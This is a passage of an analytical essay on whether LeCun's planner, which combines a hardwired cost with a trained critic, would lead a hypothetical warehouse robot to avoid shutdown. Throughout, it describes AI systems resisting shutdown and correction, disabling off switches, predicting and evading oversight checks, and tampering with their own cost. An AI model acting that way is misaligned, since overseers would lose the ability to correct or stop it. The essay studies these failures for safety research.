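Training can correct a critic's error, because it keeps fitting the critic to the hardwired cost. Suppose each recorded shutdown at the charger moves critic B's prediction a tenth of the way from its current value towards the actual cost of 0. After seven shutdowns, the prediction has dropped from 10 to 4.8. Driving around the warehouse has a cost of 5, so the robot now stays at its charger, and each night's shutdown there corrects the prediction further.

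But if the robot escapes every night, it never records a shutdown at the charger, and the prediction can stay at 10 indefinitely. The opposite error is easier to correct, because if the critic wrongly predicts a low cost for being off somewhere, the planner lets the shutdown happen, the camera records the high cost, and the critic learns from it. Errors that favour survival can therefore outlast errors that favour shutdown, even if both are equally common at first.

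An escape can also produce data that seem to confirm Critic B's error. If the technician catches the robot in an aisle and switches it off there, the robot blocks the others and the camera records a future cost of 10. Critic B had predicted that cost for any shutdown. The prediction was wrong for a shutdown at the charger but right for one in the aisle, and the shutdown happened in the aisle because the robot escaped.

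Operators can break this cycle by cutting the power remotely on randomly chosen nights, so the planner's choices no longer determine which shutdowns enter the data. The CoinRun result gives some hope that a few of these shutdowns would be enough. The critic could also learn from imagined shutdowns at the charger, if the world model predicts them correctly and the hardwired cost scores them sensibly.

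*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that an agent with harmful goals might behave well for as long as it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. This applies less directly to LeCun's critic, which learns to predict recorded costs and is not reinforced for good results. If a robot accepted shutdown only while people watched, those shutdowns would still produce records that correct the critic's predictions, though perhaps only for shutdowns that people watch.

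Correcting the critic with more data won't always stop it from favouring survival. In *The perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) considers an agent whose learned motivations are trained to approximate future reward ever more closely. He argues that these motivations tend to end up fitting the reward function too well, so the agent exploits the function's errors and special cases. Applied to survival, this means that further training can make a misgeneralising critic accurate, but an accurate critic still favours staying on whenever that lowers the hardwired cost.

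Designers could instead stop or limit certain updates to the learned motivations. Byrnes thinks this can help, but it makes the result depend on the order in which the agent learned things. The agent also has to extend its early concepts to situations they never covered. He offers no neat solution. If designers froze critic B after its training, it would keep its mistake about the charger.

### When an agent protects its present goals

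So far the robot has avoided correction only by accident, because it avoided shutdown. An agent might also avoid correction deliberately. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examine when an ideal agent would change its own goal if it could. Their answer depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow from | Result |
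|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | either its present or its later way of choosing | seeks an easier goal |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present way of choosing | indifferent to changes |
| Realistic | its present goal | its later way of choosing | avoids changes that would harm its present goal |

Their example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every outcome the maximum score. The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because it judges the future by the new one. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving the maximum score. The ignorant agent may or may not replace its goal, because it doesn't foresee that doing so would affect its play. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, which its current goal rates as bad, so it keeps its current goal.

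Everitt and colleagues regard the realistic agent as the safe one if its goal is right. If the goal is wrong, they expect the agent to resist designers who try to change it. An agent whose goal changes as it learns may have an incentive to stop learning, and it may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected score. If the robot explored less, it would have fewer chances to discover that a shutdown at the charger is harmless.

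LeCun's planner scores predicted states with its present critic, so it isn't hedonistic. Its world model determines whether it is ignorant or realistic. Suppose a technician comes to correct critic B. If the world model covers only aisles, parcels and batteries, the planner predicts no effect from the correction and has no reason to avoid it. A richer world model might predict that corrected robots stay at their chargers and let technicians switch them off. The present critic would then assign those off states a cost of 10, and the planner would favour a plan in which the technician never reaches the robot.

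LeCun describes the agent's ultimate goal as a low hardwired cost over the long run. By that standard, a corrected critic is a better forecast, and an agent that treated the critic's output as a forecast would have a reason to accept the correction. But the planner makes the output part of its goal by adding it to the total it minimises, and it uses its current critic to evaluate everything beyond its planning horizon. The benefit of a better critic therefore affects the planner's choice only if it appears as a lower hardwired cost within the few steps the planner simulates.

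The theorems are about ideal agents that know exactly which of their actions would change them. Ordinary Q-learning or Sarsa updates don't count as self-modification under these theorems, because the agent follows one fixed learning procedure throughout. The results therefore give a reason to expect that a planner that can predict its own retraining would resist it, but they don't show that a robot trained with today's methods would learn to predict it.

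### Could the critic become an optimiser with its own aims?

Critic B can cause trouble without having any aims, since a lookup table with the same four numbers would make the planner behave the same way. Hubinger and colleagues described a different danger in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A trained model might learn to search for ways to achieve some objective, although nobody trained it to search. They call this mesa-optimisation. If the objective differed from the one the designers intended, such a critic might choose its outputs to steer the planner.

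Langosco and colleagues treat misgeneralisation and mesa-optimisation as separate phenomena and say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent can pursue the wrong goal without containing a second optimiser. A learned optimiser could also have the right objective but pursue it in an unwelcome way. For example, a predictor could make its own predictions come true.

In a comment on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Steven Byrnes is "moderately optimistic" that a value function can remain just a value function, reasoning that designers can tailor each module's structure and training quite narrowly to its job. He relies on his post *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, which argues that learning algorithms mostly produce what training optimises them for, along with whatever is useful for that purpose or arises as a side effect. He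 concedes that this is only a general expectation, because we may overlook a strategy that serves the training objective, and simple behaviours can arise by chance.

LeCun's method for training the critic fits Byrnes's argument well. The loss compares the critic's prediction with a cost already recorded in memory, so steering the planner would not reduce that error. Over time, though, the critic's outputs affect which situations the robot enters and therefore which costs the memory records. The escape that ended in an aisle is one example, but it resulted from an ordinary prediction error, not from any search by the critic.

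One argument in the discussion under the post is that LeCun's agent already has a planner, so there is little pressure on training to build another optimiser inside a module. Another commenter replies that every module has to optimise something to do its job. The post also raises the question of how separate the modules will stay, particularly if designers train the whole system together, because the world model or the configurator might then start to learn ways of acting. Byrnes's optimism is therefore easiest to justify for a critic that designers train separately, on recorded costs alone. Even then, it concerns only hidden aims, and a critic without them can still favour survival, correctly or by mistake.

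### Features to manage or failures to remove?

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) argues that instrumental goals are features of advanced AI systems, and that people should manage them rather than try to eliminate them as bugs. He starts from Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If someone wants a house, bricks and beams become necessary, though nothing in the nature of a brick aims at a house. Similarly, once designers give an AI system a long-term end, it needs certain things to achieve that end, and staying switched on may be one of them.

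Fourie adds a second origin, the accidental combination of separate causes, such as a habit from training and a situation that the system's designers did not anticipate. His first origin corresponds to the accurate critic, and his second roughly to the misgeneralising one. He thinks that neither can be eliminated, because the first follows from the goal itself and nobody can foresee every combination of causes behind the second.

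This argument is more convincing for the accurate critic. Debugging won't change a correct prediction, so designers have to alter the cost, the consequences of shutdown or the actions available to the planner. Critic B's prediction for the charger is false, and a few recorded shutdowns could correct it. Designers should fix known errors like this one even though nobody can prevent all of them in advance.

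Fourie suggests, among other measures, shortening the effective planning horizon, which would make self-preservation less necessary. In LeCun's design, the critic estimates the cost of what comes after the simulated steps, so designers would have to both simulate fewer steps and give distant costs less weight in the critic's estimate, for example by lowering its discount factor. In the earlier parcel example, the robot had a reason to stay on until it had delivered its parcel. If the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5, delivering and then stopping has a cost of 1 + 0.5 − 1.25 = 0.25, which is more than the 0 for stopping at once. This removes the robot's reason to avoid the off switch, but also its reason to deliver the parcel.

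## How much assurance does a fixed cost still give once a critic is added?

Lowering the discount factor changes the critic, but LeCun's safety argument rests on the fixed cost, which training does not change. How much the fixed cost can guarantee depends on how the planner combines it with the critic's output.

### The case for a fixed cost

LeCun writes that the hardwired cost must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If an agent could retrain its own measure of discomfort, it could lower its cost without changing anything in the world. Fixing the measure prevents this and also gives the critic a fixed target. Each new record trains the critic to predict the same hardwired cost, however poor its current predictions are. The guardrails are terms in this fixed part, so learning cannot delete them from the formula.

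LeCun also thinks that machines will not try to survive or dominate unless someone builds in that drive. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argues that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. The article started an argument on Facebook with Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces that argument.

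Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the person intervenes with probability p, and pressing the button has a fixed cost k. The robot expects 1 − k if it presses and 1 − p if it doesn't, so it presses whenever k is less than p. In Russell's example, k is 0, so the robot presses if there is any chance it will be switched off. It does this without a critic or a built-in survival instinct.

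LeCun answered that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective, as they put brakes in cars: "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" In Russell's model, a safeguard raises k, the cost of pressing the button. If k is greater than the value of the coffee, the robot never presses the button. Zador thought that k would be high even without a safeguard, because people would retaliate against a robot that attacked them.

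A safeguard term protects only against dangers the designers have thought of. For dangers they haven't, LeCun wanted a way to add new terms quickly. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks some years before. Russell thought the example supported his side, since a competent company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun found it unremarkable, because people correct laws and incentives in the same way. But people can make such corrections only if the system lets them, and a system that avoids being stopped might not.

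LeCun also replied that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, which is true only if the critic hasn't misgeneralised. In another reply, he called instrumental subgoals "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and cited orangutans, which don't dominate one another although dominance might be useful. But nothing in his 2022 planner makes instrumental goals weaker. It adds the critic's output to the hardwired cost, so a predicted cost of 5 counts as much as a handwritten penalty of 5.

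In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complains that neither side discussed the right question, which is how likely it is that seeking power is the best behaviour or that an agent learns to seek it. Russell's model shows that avoiding shutdown can be optimal and LeCun's brakes show that it need not be, but neither gives a probability.

LeCun still held his position in August 2025, when he proposed an architecture that lets an AI system act only to achieve the goals people set for it, "subject to guardrails", as TechSpot reports in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simple rules, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes one against swinging an arm near people, especially while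 holding a kitchen knife. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025), he asked for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

In October 2026, LeCun told a reporter that he had "zero concerns" about a recent series of incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He blamed leaky sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain the agents) and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). His argument is about containment, so it isn't evidence of how well a hardwired cost would work. If he is right about the agents, they also illustrate Russell's point, because they did harm while pursuing the objective people had given them.

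### How much a critic's error can cost

The fixed cost has the most influence if the planner uses the critic only once per plan. Suppose the planner adds up the discounted hardwired costs of H simulated steps and uses the critic only to estimate the cost of what comes after the last one. Assume a perfect world model, and let e be the critic's largest error, in any state, in estimating the lowest future cost the agent could achieve from there.

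The planner's estimate for a plan is then the hardwired cost of H steps plus γᴴ times the critic's output for the last state. Only the last term can be wrong, so the estimate is off by at most γᴴe. The best plan may look worse than it is by that amount while another plan looks better by the same amount. The planner's choice can therefore be up to 2γᴴe worse than the best one. The robot plans again after each action and can lose this much every time, so with later losses discounted, the total loss is at most

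2γᴴe × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γᴴe / (1 − γ)

This is a standard type of bound in dynamic programming, the mathematics of step-by-step decisions. With γ = 0.9 and e = 1, the bound is 11.8 for a horizon of 5 steps and 2.4 for a horizon of 20. A longer horizon lowers the bound because the hardwired cost then scores more of the future directly.

Now suppose a technician is about to switch off the warehouse robot, which can disable the switch immediately at a hardwired cost of 2. The hardwired cost is otherwise the same whether the robot is on or off, so the best choice is to do nothing. But the critic wrongly predicts that the future cost will be 5 higher if the robot is off. At a horizon of 5 steps, this error counts for 5 × 0.9⁵ = 2.95, which is more than 2, so the planner disables the switch. At a horizon of 20 steps, it counts for 5 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.61, so the planner leaves the switch alone. The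 shortest horizon at which the planner leaves the switch alone is nine steps, where the error counts for 1.94.

This result supports LeCun, since a planner that looks far enough ahead follows the fixed cost despite a bad critic. However, the horizon it needs depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the robot would have to simulate 92 steps before the same error counted for less than 2, and its world model would have to stay accurate over all of them. If disabling the switch added nothing to the fixed cost, no horizon would be long enough.

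Even when the critic fits its data perfectly, e does not vanish. A critic trained on the memory predicts the costs that followed the robot's past behaviour, while e measures the distance from the best behaviour available. A robot that has always handled shutdowns clumsily may have an accurate record of high costs that it could now avoid.

### Adding the critic at every step

LeCun's planner, however, adds the critic's output at every simulated step, without discounting. If the technician switches the robot off at the first step, the error of 5 enters the total again at each later step:

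| How the planner uses the critic | Weight of the error, 5 steps | Weight of the error, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the horizon, discounted | 2.95 | 0.61 |
| At every step, discounted | 18.4 | 39.5 |
| At every step, undiscounted | 25 | 100 |

Disabling the switch still costs 2, so in the lower two rows the planner disables it at either horizon. Planning further ahead now increases the error's effect. LeCun's simple recipe, in which the critic predicts the hardwired cost at one later moment, would produce smaller numbers. An error of 5 in discounted future cost corresponds to an error of 0.5 there, which adds up to 2.5 over 5 steps and 10 over 20, both still more than the cost of disabling the switch.

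An accurate critic can also mislead this planner. Suppose shutdown would raise the future cost by 1, and disabling the switch costs 2. Accepting shutdown is better, but over five steps the planner counts the correct forecast of 1 five times, for a total of 5, so it disables the switch. The same problem can arise in other decisions. A robot might detour to a charger now at a cost of 8, or pass another charger two steps later and recharge there at a cost of 6. If it waits, the critic correctly predicts a future cost of 6 after each of the first two steps, and then the robot incurs the 6. The planner adds these to get 18, so it chooses the detour.

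LeCun's planner adds TC(new state) and subtracts nothing, so the 1999 theorem on extra rewards by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell doesn't guarantee that the additional cost is harmless. The theorem applies only if the extra amount at each step is γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) for some score Φ.

Could the critic's output happen to have the right form anyway? Suppose the robot can wait in any state s. The condition then requires TC(s) = γΦ(s) − Φ(s). If it can also move from s to another state s′, the condition requires

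TC(s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

But waiting in s′ requires TC(s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s′). Both requirements can hold only if Φ(s) = Φ(s′), and then TC(s) = TC(s′) too. The critic would have to give the same output for all the states the robot can move between, which would make it useless for choosing a plan.

Designers could instead use the critic as the score and add γTC(new state) − TC(old state) at each step. With discounting, the sum over H steps is γᴴTC(last state) − TC(first state). Every plan starts from the same state, so TC(first state) doesn't affect the choice. The other term, γᴴTC(last state), equals the critic's contribution when the planner uses it once at the horizon, so the error in the switch example would again count for 2.95 or 0.61. This term and any error in it remain because the planner stops after H steps, as they do in a task that ends.

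LeCun could accept all this and keep his design. He writes that the planner "generally" sums the costs over time, and he leaves many details open. A builder could use the critic only at the horizon.

### What can change around a fixed formula

Even if the formula for the hardwired cost can't change, its influence on the planner can, because the configurator sets the weights of both the hardwired cost and the critic. At a horizon of 20 steps, with the critic used once, the robot left the switch alone because the critic's error of 0.61 was less than the hardwired cost of 2 for disabling it. If the configurator multiplies the critic's weight by four, the weighted error is 2.43 and the robot disables the switch. Cutting the weight of the hardwired term to a quarter has the same effect, because the cost of disabling the switch falls to 0.5, which is less than the error of 0.61.

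The other terms can also outweigh a guardrail that is just one term in a sum. If pushing past a technician has a penalty of 10, the planner will still choose a plan that does so and lowers the other terms by 12. LeCun's phrase "subject to guardrails" suggests a stricter planner that discards every plan predicted to break a rule, however much the plan would lower the other terms. The critic could not override such a rule. In the 2022 paper, however, the guardrails are cost terms.

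The formula's input can change too. The hardwired cost is computed from a state that the perception module or the world model has learned to represent, and both may keep learning. Suppose a hardwired term adds 10 whenever one number in the state, the distance to the nearest person in metres, drops below 1. After some retraining, the perception module outputs twice the number for the same distance. A person 0.6 metres away now appears as 1.2, so the robot drives past her without a penalty, even though the formula is unchanged.

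LeCun also says that the cost module can pass gradients (information about which changes would lower the cost) back to the perception module and the world model, for learning as well as planning. If designers used these gradients to train the perception module, it could learn to represent dangerous situations as comfortable ones, because this would lower the cost. Training it only to represent and predict the world would not reward this, though the meaning of a number in its output could still change by accident. Direct readings, such as battery voltage or motor temperature, are much less exposed to the problem.

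In a discussion under his 2023 post on LeCun's paper, Byrnes asked how an immutable cost is supposed to be computed from a representation that keeps changing. Roman Leventov, another forum writer, suggested treating immutability as a matter of degree. Engineers could let the world model learn slowly enough for the critic, the monitoring tools and people's understanding to keep up, or update it only between versions of the agent. He thought the world model's higher levels might have to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time. This would protect the link between the formula and the world, but the agent would lose much of the learning that LeCun designed it to do.

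In the 2019 Facebook debate, LeCun expected AI to be easier to control than people because we can "directly modify their intrinsic objective function". This is also in tension with his 2022 proposal to protect the hardwired cost even from external modification. Perhaps he means that engineers may replace the cost between versions but nothing may alter it during operation. In 2019 he also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that handlers could teach an agent to behave without reprogramming it. If the critic is that part, what people teach the agent after its release is no better protected than the critic's other predictions.

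### Are the hardwired terms themselves safe?

Years before the 2022 paper, LeCun had told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation, according to a magazine article that he quoted in the 2019 debate. The paper includes a hardwired cost for low energy reserves and calls it hunger. Byrnes argues that such costs give an agent reasons to escape human control. He considers the reply that we could simply treat our machines well. He says that people with the same drives can be lovely colleagues, but that they also have motives such as kindness and friendship. Without these, an agent would cooperate only as long as it benefited from doing so.

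LeCun does want such motives, in the form of empathy and a liking for human company, but Byrnes points out that nobody knows what code would produce them. He guesses at one method, in which people score each frame of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy. A neural network learns to predict the scores, and engineers then freeze it and place it in the hardwired cost. That part of the cost would therefore be learned, and freezing it would preserve its mistakes.

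In one of Byrnes's examples, the robot discovers that films of happy people also score well. It starts making its own, and finds that certain image textures raise the score even more. In another, it ties people to beds and keeps them on heroin, and they thank it for the next dose. A commenter replied that LeCun's hardwired cost would read the world model's representation instead of raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the problem but doubted it would remove it. People would then have to label representations they can't interpret. If someone feels well physically but is distressed, the right label would depend on whether the representation is about their physical or emotional state.

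Simple guardrails are easier to defend. A term that penalises fast arm movements near people requires a reliable person detector, which engineers can test, but it doesn't require a theory of empathy. "Submission to humans", the guardrail that matters most for an off switch, is much harder for a designer to specify.

### A planner that looks for errors

The critic has to predict costs for plans unlike any in its training data, and Byrnes argues that the planner makes this harder by searching for plans that the critic rates too favourably. Suppose that 999 plans in every 1,000 have a true cost of 3, which the critic predicts correctly. The remaining plan has a true cost of 6, but the critic predicts −4. The average error is only 0.01. A planner that tries 10 plans at random has about a 1% chance of including a bad one. A planner that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance, and it chooses a bad plan whenever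 it finds one.

Training reduces the critic's average error over the states in the memory, but the earlier bound depends on its largest error in any state the planner can reach. In this example the average is 0.01 and the maximum is 10. A critic can therefore pass an ordinary accuracy test but offer very little assurance.

Richard Ngo and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a better world model can increase the damage, because the robot gets better at reaching the states that the critic overrates. In the switch example, however, the robot became safer when it looked 20 steps ahead instead of 5, which requires a good world model. Longer simulation helps when it lets the hardwired cost replace the critic, but it does harm when the planner uses it to reach more of the states in which the critic is wrong.

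This error tends to correct itself once the robot carries out the plan and the memory records the true cost of 6, unlike an error that makes shutdown look bad. That is somewhat reassuring in a warehouse, where one bad plan wastes a few minutes. But Byrnes has in mind agents that can invent new technology, and their first serious mistake might be impossible to undo.

When LeCun suggested in the 2019 debate that one AI system could set the objectives of another, much as the discriminator does in adversarial training, Bengio replied that discriminators and critics tend to be biased. He said this is why actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning use the critic only as a baseline, not as the objective. If two actions earn rewards of 3 and 5 and the critic predicted 4, the algorithm learns from the differences, −1 and +1. If the critic wrongly predicted 10, the differences are −7 and −5, and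 the second action is still ahead by 2. The error cancels because it applies equally to both actions. LeCun's planner compares the critic's outputs for different states, where the errors can differ.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue more generally that training never produces a model that fully meets its objective. They split the shortfall into three parts:

loss of the trained model − lowest possible loss = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

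None of the three errors can be negative, so the model meets its objective only if all of them are zero. For a critic, optimisation error remains when engineers stop training early. Estimation error comes from limited data, such as a memory with no shutdowns at a charger. Approximation error remains if no setting of the network's parameters would give the right predictions. Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most serious, because limited data change the objective the model is actually trained on. They also note that a deployed model can alter its own future data, as the robot did when it escaped and the technician caught it in an aisle.

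Maier and colleagues go on to argue from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it hard enough. Under strong optimisation, the gap between the designers' goals and the system's could make it do the opposite of what they intended. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation would cause this, Maier and colleagues call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

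The first part of this argument is sound but proves little, because a single misclassified image is enough to show that a classifier doesn't fully meet its objective. The planning bound shows that a small error can have small consequences if it is small everywhere. The rest of the argument relies on the claim that capable agents tend to resist control, which LeCun disputes. A hardwired cost has none of the three training errors, because nobody trains it, but it can still have the second gap that Maier and colleagues describe, between what designers want and what they write down.

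### Would people see it coming?

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post by Ivan Vendrov, is more hopeful because LeCun's agent plans explicitly, so people could inspect a plan before the robot carries it out and reject any that leads to a catastrophic state. In the switch example, the log would show a plan to disable the switch, a hardwired cost of 2 for doing so, and a critic's output that is 5 higher for being off. An engineer could see that the critic's 5 had outweighed the hardwired 2, which wouldn't be possible with an agent that goes straight from camera image to action.

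The assurance depends on understanding what the predicted states mean. One commenter objected that the world model is still a large collection of learned numbers. Byrnes, commenting on the same post, says interpretability looks extraordinarily hard in this design and even harder in others. Vendrov answers that we at least know the agent acted because it predicted a particular low-cost state. He concedes that a sufficiently capable agent could learn to predict the checks and avoid them. In its fast mode, the agent also makes no plan that anyone could inspect.

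Vendrov doesn't think the hardwired cost would let designers predict whether the agent is safe. Most of the agent's abilities lie in its world model and its drives are simple, so its behaviour emerges from the interaction between the two, and people would have to test it thoroughly after training. He borrows a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, costs ten times as much. Safety would then depend largely on whether everyone who deploys such an agent pays for the testing.

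Leventov would build part of the checking into the agent. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), named after LeCun's hierarchical world model, proposes an "Altruism Controller". This module would keep statistics on how much of a plan's cost comes from terms about people and how much from terms about power, resources or curiosity. The usual proportions would depend on the context. Energy use dominates when a robot plans an arm movement, but the welfare of people nearby should dominate when it plans its day. If a day plan depended unusually heavily on the robot's own battery, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or have the configurator change the planner's settings.

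In the switch example, such a controller might detect that the critic's aversion to being off had determined the plan. It would need to know what the critic's output represents, which is easier if the critic has separate submodules than if it produces a single number. It would also have to learn what is unusual, so it too could misgeneralise. Leventov also suggests adding critic components that judge whether a plan shows a sound grasp of ethics, science and other disciplines. One commenter had no idea what code would do this, even if one person's opinion determined what counts as sound.

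Leventov offers no guarantee. He says that the robot might tamper with the controller, and that if it could do that, it could also tamper with the "immutable" cost. Excluding the hardwired cost from training doesn't stop an agent with access to its own files from editing that cost, so engineers would have to protect it separately.

### Setting the critic's weight to zero

Setting the critic's weight to zero shows which of these failures it causes. The robot in the switch example then accepts shutdown at every horizon, because disabling the switch costs 2 and gains nothing. Future costs are also no longer counted repeatedly. The other failures remain, and a fixed cost never gave any assurance against them. Russell's coffee robot still presses its button, and a robot with a hardwired term for hunger still avoids a shutdown if it foresees an empty battery within its planning horizon. The person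 0.6 metres away still appears to be at a safe distance, and a frozen empathy score is still high for the wrong films.

Adding a critic removes a narrower guarantee, that the planner always picks the plan with the lowest hardwired cost among the futures it simulates, as far as its world model is right. With a critic, the planner may accept a higher hardwired cost now in return for a future saving that never comes. But a robot without a critic would be short-sighted, and would set off with a nearly empty battery whenever the stall lay beyond its planning horizon.

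Designers could recover part of the guarantee by limiting the critic's range. If its output always lies between 0 and 10 and the planner uses it once, five steps ahead, it can change the comparison between two plans by at most 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9. The critic then can't outweigh a hardwired penalty of 6 for disabling the switch on its own, however wrong its output is. If the planner adds the critic's output at all five steps without discounting, the penalty has to exceed 50. In either case, the critic can't predict any cost above 10, and the penalty applies only to what the designers described, so a robot that rolls away down the back corridor without disabling the switch wouldn't incur it.

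## Which systems in use have such a critic, and has any been seen to protect itself?

The warehouse robot is a made-up example. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested for shutdown avoidance in a planner that has both a hardwired cost and a trained critic. Nobody seems to have published a working version of LeCun's full cost module either. Researchers have built planners with a fixed cost and no critic, planners with a critic and no hardwired cost, and agents with critics that don't plan. Most shutdown tests use language models, which work differently from all of these.

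### Planners built on LeCun's programme

LeCun's 2022 paper proposes training world models as joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA turns each observation into a list of numbers, called its representation, and learns to predict the next representation instead of every pixel of the next image. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version called V-JEPA 2-AC that controls a robot arm. The researchers first trained its encoder, the network that produces the representations, on a large collection of videos. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of recordings of people steering an arm by remote control. The recordings included no rewards or labels for success.

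To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

‖predicted representation after T steps − representation of the goal picture‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The arm carries out the first action, and the planner starts again. The encoder and the predictor are learned, the distance formula is fixed, and there is no critic. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, people supply two extra pictures of intermediate stages, and the system switches from one picture to the next after a set number of steps. In LeCun's design, a critic could measure progress towards such subgoals.

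The tests of V-JEPA 2-AC did not involve shutdown, and the arm could have done little to avoid it. Each action is a small change in the position, angle or grip of its hand, and the predictor learned from four-second clips. A planner of this kind could still have a reason to avoid shutdown if its world model predicted a shutdown, because an arm that stops halfway remains short of its goal. Russell's coffee robot has the same reason, and it has no critic either.

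Freezing the encoder keeps a fixed formula from slowly coming to measure something else, but it doesn't ensure that the distance measured the right thing to begin with. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate prediction doesn't determine which of two goals is closer. Suppose two goals lie at (1, 0) and (0, 2) from the current state, so the first is closer. If we stretch the first coordinate by a factor of four and adjust the predictor to match, the predictions are exactly as good as before, but the goals now lie at (4, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is closer.

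This is one reason researchers have begun to replace the plain distance with a learned value. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues start from a handwritten cost of 1 for every step on which the agent isn't at its goal. They train the encoder so that the distance between two representations approximates the discounted sum of that cost. The table compares their best variant with a JEPA trained mainly on prediction. In the wall task, a dot has to pass through a door, and in the maze task, it has to find its way through an unfamiliar layout.

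| Task | Successful plans, ordinary JEPA | Successful plans, learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, small steps | 55% | 71% |
| Wall, larger steps | 89% | 96% |
| Maze | 54% | 63% |

Destrade and colleagues conclude from the remaining failures that the learned values are inaccurate, probably most of all for states that are far apart. Training includes few such pairs, and the signal is weak at long distances. LeCun wants a critic mainly to predict distant costs, so this weakness would matter in his design too.

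Sommer and Schilling train a critic on recordings to estimate the number of steps to the goal, and their planner applies it only to the last predicted state. On a task with two rooms and a doorway, the critic raised the success rate of a standard search method from 84% to 100% in the 25-step version and from 13% to 73% in the 100-step version. The critic didn't help with a different world model, where the rate in the 100-step version went from 52% to 49%. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) also adds a learned measure of time to the goal to a frozen JEPA, again without rewards.

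These planners replace the fixed distance with a learned value, whereas LeCun's planner would keep a hardwired cost alongside the critic. Destrade and colleagues use their handwritten cost as a training target, and their planner never computes it directly.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an accurate critic for that cost would predict a future cost of 10 for an agent permanently shut down before reaching its goal, and 0 for an agent at its goal, whether on or off. It would therefore predict a lower cost for staying on until the agent arrived, and the same cost either way afterwards. But the training recordings contain no off states, because nobody can switch off the dot in the maze, so the actual critic has learned nothing about them.

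### Agents with a critic for reward or harm

TD-MPC agents plan with a learned world model and a critic. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a planner that improves a set of action sequences at every step, and a critic that scores the last state the world model predicts for each sequence. The critic trains on stored experience. Because the planner uses the critic only once per plan, the earlier bound on the effect of a critic's error is a better guide here than for LeCun's planner. But that bound assumed that the cost of the simulated steps was exact. *Time-to-Goal* groups TD-MPC2 with agents that learn models for maximising reward or value, so even the score for the simulated steps is an estimate, and no hardwired cost limits the critic's influence.

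*Beyond Policy Alignment* changes the planner to use several critics and lower a state's value when they disagree about it. This form of pessimism might make the planner prefer to stay on. Suppose two critics both give a running state a value of 10, but give an off state, which neither has seen in training, values of 4 and 16. Both states average 10. If the planner subtracts half the gap between the critics, the off state drops to 4, and the planner favours running. The paper doesn't report a test of whether this happens.

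Agents in the Dreamer family also learn a world model, but they use it to train a policy and don't plan with it when they act, as Sommer and Schilling point out. A bias in the critic would therefore affect the agent's behaviour through the policy, as in LeCun's fast mode.

Other critics predict harm. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) adds a cost critic to an existing world-model learner and tests it in battles from the game StarCraft, where the cost counts casualties. On one map, the agents with the cost critic had two to three fewer casualties than those without it, and they won more often. This shows that a cost critic can teach agents to preserve themselves when the designers make casualties the cost, but it isn't evidence that a critic would teach this from a cost that omits survival. The paper measures the accuracy of its cost predictions only on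 simulated robots with a speed limit, so it isn't known how well the agents predicted casualties.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use cost critics to restrain an agent that is already trained. A user sets a budget for the total cost of an episode. Several critics predict the future cost of each possible action, and the shield uses the highest prediction. If B is the remaining budget and Q the predicted cost, the shield multiplies the action's original weight by

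exp(−max(Q − B, 0))

With a remaining budget of 5, an action with a predicted cost of 4 keeps its full weight, and one with a predicted cost of 7 keeps about 14%. The user's budget is fixed, and the critics don't change once the agent is in use. The shielded agent matched or lowered the average cost in all five simulated tasks and earned more reward in four of them.

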